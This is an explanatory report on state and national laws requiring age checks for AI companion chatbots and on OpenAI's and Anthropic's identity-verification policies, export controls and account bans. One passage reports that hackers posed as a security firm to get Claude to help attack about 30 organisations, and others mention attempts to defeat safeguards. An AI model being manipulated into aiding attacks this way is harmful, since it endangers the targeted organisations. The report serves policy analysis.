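The regulations are due by 1 January 2027. In late November the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026) listed them as still under review. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, welcomed them in its *SB 976 Rulemaking Comments* (2026), saying they protect both privacy and speech. The technology trade association CCIA argues in its *Comments on CA SB 976 Rulemaking* (2026) that age verification raises constitutional problems and that companies should be responsible only for users they actually know are minors.

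If the company instead protects everyone, Elena does not have to prove her age, but she gets a more limited chatbot:

- It does not use earlier conversations, so tomorrow she has to explain her divorce again.
- It stops after an hour of continuous use and after two hours in a day.
- It sends no push notifications.
- It must not express romantic interest, claim to have feelings, praise her excessively or encourage her to rely on it for emotional support.
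- It must not try to diagnose or treat her, unless it is a regulated medical device.

The company may relax the limits on memory, time and notifications for a user only if it actually knows that she is not a child. Even the time limit affects her privacy slightly, because to count her two hours the company has to recognise her when she returns, which requires at least a cookie in her browser.

SB 1119 also gives companies a reason to exclude children. A company that does so must check users' ages and publish how it checks them, but it avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits. For a small company, turning away under-18s may be the cheapest option, and all its adult users would then need an age check. The law weakens this incentive by exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million from the audits until 2032.

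Some of the law's protections require companies to keep more information about children. If a company decides that a child is in imminent danger of suicide and warns a parent, it must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. Bereaved parents in Britain had struggled to get such records from social media companies. But a teenager who knows about the rule may be less willing to tell a chatbot that anything is wrong.

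The penalty is up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents on their behalf, can also sue.

### New York's twelve features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to both Levy and the text in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026). Elena can start a conversation without a check, but the company must first establish that she is not a minor before it gives her any of twelve "unsafe" features. Until then, the chatbot may not do the following:

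- suggest that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
- deceive minors about being a machine
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- present anything as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals
- flatter the user
- ask about the user's feelings without being prompted
- use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours ago
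- promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help
- put keeping the user engaged ahead of its own safety rules
- produce or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material
- simulate companionship in any other way that the attorney general bans by regulation.

The unverified version could explain to Elena how a court divides property, but it could not use information from tonight's conversation in one tomorrow. If she asked which of two letters to her husband sounded kinder, it could not present the answer as its own opinion.

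To unlock these features, Elena needs an age check. Self-declaration counts only if a user says she is a minor. The company must offer more than one method. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, reports that at least one option must not depend solely on government ID, and LaCasse describes the rule similarly. The law's text is looser, requiring that at least one method either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the chatbot company. A company could therefore offer two methods that both need a passport, as long as an outside verifier handled one of them and passed on only the result. That would keep Elena's name from the chatbot company but would not help someone who has no documents.

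The rule on alternatives is also temporary. It applies until the attorney general's regulations take effect, either under this law or under the state's earlier law on addictive social media feeds. Those regulations could be stricter or looser. A company may use the information only to determine age and, regardless of those regulations, must delete it immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires it to be kept. This is much stricter than the GUARD Act, and a breach like Discord's would have exposed fewer passports under this rule.

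The Business Council, which represents New York employers, argued in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the age-check requirement in an earlier version of the bill contradicted its "actual knowledge" standard. The final text still has this tension. It defines a covered minor as someone the company actually knows is under 18, so a company that knows nothing about its users has no covered minors. But the company must also have used an approved method to check users' ages, so not knowing is no defence. A company can be fined up to $25,000 per violation, so one that gave 1,000 unchecked users one barred feature each could owe up to $25 million.

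New York's law stops protecting Elena from these features once she has proved her age. That makes sense for opinions and memory, which many adults want, but less sense for encouraging suicide or telling someone not to seek help, since several of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern adults. New York could have banned those two features for everyone without checking ages. Its 2025 law does require chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts in users of any age.

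### Colorado, Britain and Australia

Colorado's governor signed a chatbot law on 29 May 2026, and its duties begin on the same day as New York's. The law requires companies to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate users' ages, including users without accounts, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). If a company knows a user is a minor, it may not offer rewards for using the chatbot. It must also try to prevent sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence, and provide tools for managing privacy and account settings.

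If a company in Colorado estimates Elena's age and remains unsure, it can give her the full version because it does not know that she is a minor. In New York, she would get the restricted version. Colorado's approach puts less pressure on companies to ask adults for documents, but it lets more teenagers use the full version. If Elena has no account, the company has little besides the conversation to base an estimate on, so it might ask her to log in or scan her face. The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed draft rules in August 2026. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same estimation methods to satisfy both Colorado and California.

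Britain's Online Safety Act requires highly effective age checks for chatbots that generate pornographic images, but its duty on pornography publishers exempts text-only material, so sexual role-play in a private written chat can fall outside that duty. In June 2026, ministers announced a minimum age of 18 for romantic companion chatbots, which would close part of this gap. Elena's general assistant would presumably need an age check only if it offered a romantic relationship.

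In Australia, industry codes registered by eSafety have applied to chatbots since March 2026. They focus on what a chatbot can produce, such as sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. Services with a high risk of producing such material must check a user's age first. A company can lower its risk by blocking the material for everyone, and an adult could then discuss her divorce without an age check.

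### What happens to an adult who refuses the check

| Approach | Where it applies | What Elena gets without a check | Effect on her anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude minors | GUARD Act, for AI companions in the Senate text; Britain's planned limit for romantic companions | Nothing | The GUARD Act requires an account, and its named proofs depend on identification |
| Protect everyone by default | California, if the company chooses this | A chatbot with no memory and a two-hour daily limit | She can remain anonymous |
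| Unlock features after a check | New York; Australia, for sexual and self-harm material | A chatbot without the listed features or material | She can remain anonymous until she wants those features |

Colorado's law differs from all of these approaches because every user gets the full version unless the company knows they are a minor. The law's effect on anonymity depends on how each company estimates age.

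The account the GUARD Act requires may affect Elena's privacy as much as the proof of age does. Even if she proved her age with a face scan and used a made-up name, the account would join all her conversations into one record. Someone who read it could probably identify her from what she had written about her job, her husband and the court hearing.

Applying the child protections to everyone by default requires the least of adults, but a company has to be willing to give adults a product with a child's limits. Memory is one of the features that make a general assistant useful for long projects, and people who work with a chatbot all day would quickly reach a two-hour limit. Large companies will therefore probably check ages in California and keep the restricted version for people who refuse the check or fail it. The text is unclear on whether a company may combine the two options this way.

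### Which general assistants count as companions

Whether these rules apply to Elena depends on how each law defines a chatbot. Suppose she writes, "My husband has left and I can't sleep," and the chatbot says it is sorry and asks whether she wants to talk.

New York's law would cover the chatbot regardless of its replies, because the law defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative system that converses in natural language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". That definition describes every major assistant. The law exempts customer service, technical help and workplace tools. Colorado's law covers publicly available systems that primarily simulate human conversation, which the law firm Seyfarth reads as aimed at general-purpose consumer chatbots.

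Under California's definition, a companion chatbot must be "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. Eichen and Leong conclude that the law is likely to cover some general assistants, because a system can qualify without being designed for companionship. They treat the ability to recall past interactions as part of the test, so a company that removed memory for all users might argue that its chatbot was no longer a companion and that SB 1119 did not apply.

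The Senate version of the GUARD Act is harder to apply. It covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or "emotional interaction" and either shows lasting affection for the user or takes part in exchanges "involving emotional disclosures". It also covers persistent characters that present themselves as sentient, fictional or social beings. Elena has made an emotional disclosure, and a sympathetic reply could count as simulated emotional interaction. Such conversations are common. Yanes cites a June 2026 RAND study in which 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 said they had asked chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. If one sympathetic exchange were enough, the Senate text would reach nearly as many chatbots as the House text. A court could avoid that result by requiring a pattern of emotional exchanges, but companies would bear the legal risk until one did.

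EFF worries that a customer-service chatbot that sympathises with an annoyed customer could also count as a companion. The bill excludes a chatbot if it gives only "contextualized replies" and cannot discuss topics outside a narrow purpose. A shop's chatbot that can discuss only orders should therefore be excluded, but one built on a general model might not be, because it might answer questions about anything. Colorado's exemption for services limited to a "narrow and discrete topic" is similarly unclear. FPF asked the attorney general to clarify it in its *Colorado ADM Chatbot Comment Letter* (2026). It isn't obvious, for example, whether a tutor that covers every school subject would qualify.

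Industry groups have asked for narrower definitions. The Business Council said New York's bill would cover educational and research tools that benefit minors. According to a California Assembly analysis of a related bill, the California Broadband & Video Association recommended borrowing New York's definition of a companion. New York's new law covers AI companions under that earlier definition and other conversational systems too.

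A narrow definition that covered only products marketed as companions would have excluded ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case, even though teenagers can use a general assistant as a friend. A definition broad enough to include ChatGPT also affects adults who use it to write emails.

### Free speech

Companies can argue that these laws restrict their speech, because a chatbot's output is words. Judge Anne Conway was not ready to accept this argument in the Setzer case. Even if she was right, the laws are open to challenge because Elena writes her own side of the conversation and has a right to receive lawful information. The Reason Foundation bases its case on her right to speak anonymously and to obtain information. This argument is strongest against the GUARD Act, which would bar her from using a companion at all unless she proved her age.

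States will rely on *Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld age checks for material that is obscene for minors. Sexual role-play may fall into that category, but most of what New York restricts does not. It is not obvious that minors lack a right to read a compliment or an opinion about a novel. Because New York's law covers a chatbot based on what the chatbot writes, challengers can argue that the law regulates content and must survive strict scrutiny.

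New York can reply that it is regulating a product's design, as governments do when they ban misleading advertising. This argument works well for a chatbot that claims to be human, because the claim is false. It also works fairly well for memory, since that rule applies whatever the conversation is about. It is weakest for opinions, because a chatbot that tells a 17-year-old it finds one argument more persuasive than another isn't necessarily deceiving anyone.

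The GUARD Act seems to have been drafted with strict scrutiny in mind. Its findings borrow the test's wording and describe protecting children from companions as "a compelling governmental interest". But challengers could argue that California's law, which lets minors use companion chatbots with limits, is less restrictive, and that the bill has no exception for parental consent. When Judge Eric Clay upheld Ohio's social media law, he relied on parental consent being only a small burden. EFF says a total ban would, for example, prevent a parent on military deployment from setting up an AI storyteller for a younger child, or an isolated teenager from practising conversation with a chatbot.

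New York's law also does not define flattery, so a tutoring chatbot that tells a pupil "good question" might be breaking it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A company could respond by making its chatbot colder towards everyone whose age it had not checked, including adults. A court could strike down the vaguest prohibitions and leave the others in force, because the law allows its parts to stand separately.

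### How a chatbot differs from a website

Supporters argue that rules written for websites are inadequate for chatbots, which respond to the individual child. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that companion chatbots generally collect and track their users' "intimate details and preferences." A website about dieting shows every visitor the same page, while a chatbot can learn that a girl dislikes her body, bring it up the next day and adjust its advice to what she says. In an announcement by the New York State Senate, James Steyer of Common Sense Media said that no one under 18 should use unsafe companion chatbots and called for strong, "privacy-protective" age assurance.

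A chatbot's harmful reply does not exist until a child's message prompts it, so nobody can label it in advance the way they can label a pornography site. Filters and parental controls can block an entire chatbot but have more trouble judging a conversation that becomes dangerous over several weeks. Restricting a chatbot's replies also does not silence an outside author, unlike removing a user's post from a social network. The case for making chatbot companies responsible for what children see is therefore stronger than the case for making websites responsible for their users' posts.

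However, this argument supports limits on what chatbots do more directly than it supports age checks. A company can stop its chatbot from claiming to be human or encouraging secrecy without knowing who is using it. The company needs to know users' ages only for features that are acceptable for adults but not for children, such as romantic role-play or long-term memory.

The intimacy that supporters emphasise also makes identification riskier for adults such as Elena, who may tell a chatbot things she has not yet told her lawyer.

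## Identity documents for access to AI models, 2025–2026

The chatbot laws require companies to find out how old their users are. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, check ages and also ask some customers to prove who they are with a passport or similar document. Some users saw the document checks as the start of an internet where everyone has to identify themselves.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

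OpenAI started with software developers, who connect their own programs to its models. Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* that an organisation would need a government ID from a supported country to use some advanced models. OpenAI attributed the requirement to a small minority of developers who deliberately broke its usage policies, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI may soon require a verified ID to access future AI models*. One document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, a limit that a developer criticised in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a post on the company's forum.

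The rules now cover more products and some ordinary accounts. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, needs a physical ID, and may have to take a selfie. Businesses may have to supply their registered address and a tax or registration number. People who fail keep the access they already had, but OpenAI will not explain a decision or let staff override it. In August 2025 one customer complained in *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* that OpenAI had refused him access even though Persona, the verification company, had approved his documents.

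In February 2026 OpenAI added identity checks for people who want its models to refuse fewer requests about cybersecurity. Individuals now also need a paid plan and a physical security key that plugs into a computer or phone. The programme, called Daybreak, is not available in every region, and OpenAI rejects anyone whose identity document shows they are under 18.

Anthropic announced its identity checks in April 2026. *Identity verification on Claude* says that a request may appear when someone uses "certain capabilities", during routine integrity checks or as part of other safety and compliance measures. The user photographs a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them there, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but its help page does not state how long that is. Its privacy policy also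 covers a template of the user's facial geometry, which may count as biometric information under some state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*.

| Check | Who has to pass it | Reason the company gives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from April 2025 | Organisations, and later some individuals, that want certain models or features | Developers who break usage policies |
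| OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, from February 2026 | People who want fewer refusals on security work | Helping defenders without helping attackers |
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Some users of consumer accounts, and some businesses | Abuse, enforcement of its policies, legal obligations |

Both companies refuse digital driving licences. The EU's over-18 credential would not work either, because these checks are meant to establish the holder's name and the credential omits it.

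### Age, abuse and export controls as causes

OpenAI's first document check applied to organisations rather than teenagers, and came five months before the company announced that it would predict users' ages. OpenAI says its page on identity verification does not cover age verification. Age rules therefore do not explain this check. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicted that the company would use the checks to block malicious developers and those in certain countries. In January 2025, OpenAI had said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have trained a model on answers from OpenAI's models, a practice known as distillation, but it did not give this as the reason for the check.

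Anthropic's case is less clear because its age and identity checks developed together. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* recounts that in December 2025 the company said it would detect users who seemed to be under 18, its minimum age, and close their accounts. IT之家's *Anthropic更新隐私政策，部分Claude用户需上传证件完成身份核验* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic added age checks to satisfy regulators in several countries and American states. The privacy policy published on 8 June 2026 put both kinds of check under one heading. According to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, the policy says that "in certain circumstances, we may ask you to verify your age or identity".

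The shared heading does not prove that the age check led to the identity check. Anthropic uses Yoti to check age and Persona to check identity, according to SQ Magazine, and gives different reasons for the two. But an identity document also shows its holder's age. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed "Under-18 usage" among the reasons the company might ban an account after verification. A check meant to prevent abuse could therefore also enforce the age limit, as OpenAI's cybersecurity check does.

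Many people suspected a different cause because of a US government order that came four days after Anthropic published the policy. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no immediate way to verify its users, as Techzine explained, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

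The original policy came before the order, so the order cannot have been the reason for it unless Anthropic knew it was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and disagreed with it. The document check was also badly suited to enforcing such an order because, as Gizmodo points out, most states' driving licences do not show citizenship and foreigners on visas can get them.

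Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, wrote that the company's update to its identity verification policy on 17 June, five days after the order, only improved the appeals process and had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos. His statement is the company's own account, but the way the dispute ended supports it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards that block some cybersecurity requests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that access returned worldwide, so foreigners could use Fable 5 again. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) had reported that the model was already back, in some versions with nationality checks, but withdrew the claim because it could not substantiate it.

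The order may still affect later decisions. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A company that had already collected its users' passports could have kept the models running for Americans, so developers have a commercial reason to learn more about their users before the next order.

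An Anthropic spokesman said that the checks applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that they gave those users a way to appeal, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). He did not say how many users were in this group. If Claude had 30 million monthly users and Anthropic flagged one in 200, it would ask 150,000 people for documents. His description is also narrower than the help page, which mentions particular capabilities and routine checks as well as flagged accounts.

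*AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), suggests that AI agents are a further cause of identity checks. It argues that when agents book flights or send emails for their users, companies need to know who gave the instructions in case something goes wrong. That is a plausible reason for future checks, but Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists agents' tasks and verification as separate changes, and says verification is meant to keep Anthropic's services "safe and secure."

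### The complaints from Russian passport holders

Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, although many Russians used it through VPNs. On 1 October 2026, users there began reporting that they had lost their accounts. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) mentions a manager at the Russian technology company Yandex and a customer who had paid $200 a month for over a year. These cases could be ordinary enforcement of a location rule.

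Later that month, Russians living abroad made similar complaints. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen who lived in New Zealand, where Claude is available, on a four-year visa. Anthropic blocked him as soon as he uploaded his passport, two days after charging him for his subscription. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar experiences. One published a letter saying that automated systems had found "a large number of signals" of policy violations, which staff had reviewed.

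Nobody outside Anthropic has established that the passports caused these bans. The company had not commented when Meduza published its report, and its list of supported regions does not mention citizenship. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, even though Claude is not available in China either. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that no independently verified evidence shows that nationality alone was responsible. Russians who passed the check would also have had little reason to post about it.

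Other explanations are possible. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic bars employees of companies registered in unsupported countries, even if the employees work elsewhere. Anthropic may also have flagged these accounts because their owners had once logged in from Russia, and asked for documents only afterwards. Or it may treat a Russian passport as a sign that someone lives in Russia unless they can show a residence permit from another country, which would affect Russians abroad like a nationality rule even though Anthropic had no formal one.

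Anthropic presented the Persona check from the start as a way to establish identity, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. So even if Anthropic did sort users by passport, this would not be a clear case of a company reusing an age check.

The bans may also have created a market for other people's documents. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reported in November that traders in Russia were verifying Claude accounts with documents belonging to citizens of other former Soviet states. Life.ru is a tabloid and relied on a Telegram channel, so the article is weak evidence of the trade's size.

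### The security case for knowing the customer

Banks must identify their customers so that criminals cannot move money anonymously. Several proposals would apply these know-your-customer checks to AI. Microsoft suggested in May 2023 that companies selling access to powerful models should know who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. To identify its foreign customers, a cloud company must establish where all its customers come from, just as a website must check adults' ages to identify children.

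The strongest argument for identity checks is that the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. If someone asks a model to find security flaws in a hospital's software, a hospital employee could use the answer to repair the system, and a criminal could use it to break in. A developer that knows nothing about the person asking has to help both or refuse both. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) therefore argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model, and proposes "strong KYC and identity verification" as an objective way to decide who gets the more capable tools.

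An identity check also makes it harder for a banned user to return. Without one, the user can open another account with a new email address. If each person may verify only one account, the user needs someone else's document. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. If each account had needed its own document, at a hypothetical $50 for a stolen or borrowed one, those accounts would have cost an extra $1.2 million.

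Identity checks have limits, since a company could afford the $1.2 million and a lone hacker needs only one borrowed passport. Verifying someone's identity also does not reveal their intentions. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences to get Claude to help attack about 30 organisations. An identity check might have exposed amateurs who made the same claim, but a state can issue genuine documents to its agents.

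In its cybersecurity programme, OpenAI asks for identity documents only from people who want the riskier capabilities. Everyone else can use the standard models without them. This matches the check to the danger much better than requiring documents from all users would.

### The case against

Privacy is a larger concern with AI accounts than with most other online accounts, because the company may be able to connect a name to everything the person has asked. Some security measures make that connection more useful to investigators. Anthropic required customers' data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so it could study attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. OpenAI warned that customers who use its cybersecurity models might not be able to prevent it from storing their data. Anthropic promises not to use identity data for training or marketing, but it will hand the data over in response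 to a valid legal demand, as any American company must.

Persona has also been criticized. Gizmodo writes that researchers found the company checking people's biometric data against government watchlists. Banks expect this screening from a company that verifies their customers, but people who use an AI model for everyday tasks may not expect it. Stored identity documents can also leak, as has happened at other verification companies.

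Document checks exclude people for reasons unrelated to how they would use a model. A security researcher may live in a country that OpenAI's programme does not cover or lack a physical ID that it accepts. Verification systems can also fail, and a defender who loses access during an attack cannot wait for an appeal. OpenAI removed some people from Daybreak after finding a technical error in its own process, then apologised and told them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval.

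The remaining objection is that attackers can avoid the checks by using open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone with a powerful enough computer to run without an account. Huxiu mentions these models as an option, though a weaker-performing one, for users who refuse to show a document. Checks on closed models therefore protect mainly against abilities that open models lack, and only until open models catch up. That delay may still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems.

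### China's real-name rules

China already links AI use to legal identity. Its Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires companies to obtain users' real identities before letting them post or send messages. Regulations on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, extend this requirement to services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video. Companies must verify users through a phone number, an identity card number or the state's online identity service, and may not let unverified users publish anything.

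Chinese regulators proposed an explicit real-name requirement for generative AI in April 2023 but left it out of the final rules that summer. The deep-synthesis regulations still apply, and companies can easily comply with them by verifying phone numbers. To sign up for a Chinese chatbot, a user enters a phone number and a code received by text message. The chatbot company does not see the user's identity card, but the phone company checked it, and scanned the user's face, when it sold the number. The police can link the chatbot account to the phone company's identity records.

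The government's stated reason was that people had used synthetic media to spread illegal information, commit fraud, damage reputations and impersonate others. Fraud and impersonation are serious problems, and OpenAI and Anthropic also cite abuse as a reason. In China, "illegal information" includes much political criticism, and users who know the authorities can trace them may avoid lawful questions as well. South Korea's real-name rule did not clearly reduce abuse.

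In China, as with South Korea's gaming curfew, the identity system came first and child protection rules later relied on it. Since 2021 game companies have had to limit under-18s to one hour of play a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and they use real-name registration to identify them. In July 2025 China introduced rules for a voluntary online identity number, which lets people register with a website without giving it their name. Companies therefore receive less personal information, but the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, runs the system.

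### How an age rule could make an identity rule easier

OpenAI has used the same vendor for identity and age checks, but it started with identity, the reverse of the order critics fear. Persona was checking the identity of OpenAI's developers by August 2025, according to the customer whom OpenAI turned away, and began handling adults' appeals against ChatGPT's age predictions in 2026. A company that had hired a vendor for age checks could just as easily ask it for names, since the vendor may already see them on the documents. Anthropic's separate contracts with Yoti and Persona count against the explanation that a shared vendor led it from one kind of check to the other.

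No court has yet tested whether *Paxton* supports identity requirements for AI models. If the government may bar foreigners or suspected criminals from using a powerful model, its lawyers could cite the ruling to argue that it may also require proof of identity. But the case concerned material that minors have no right to see, and adults have a recognised right to speak anonymously. The ruling also does not apply to the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted voluntarily, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies.

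The idea that people will get used to showing documents is conjecture. Age checks are now common, yet people who were presumably familiar with them complained about both OpenAI's and Anthropic's document checks. A survey could test the idea by measuring whether people who have passed an age check are more willing to give a chatbot company their passport than similar people who have not passed one.

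Age laws also give legislators definitions and systems they can reuse. Legislators could use New York's broad definition of an AI companion or the GUARD Act's account rule in a later bill and replace the age limit with an identity requirement, though no legislature has done so.

Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that in some American states the company refuses an account on the Claude mobile app to anyone the app store identifies as under 18. Anthropic does not need a document from the user to do this. A legislature that also wanted names would have to make Apple and Google share more information than current laws require.
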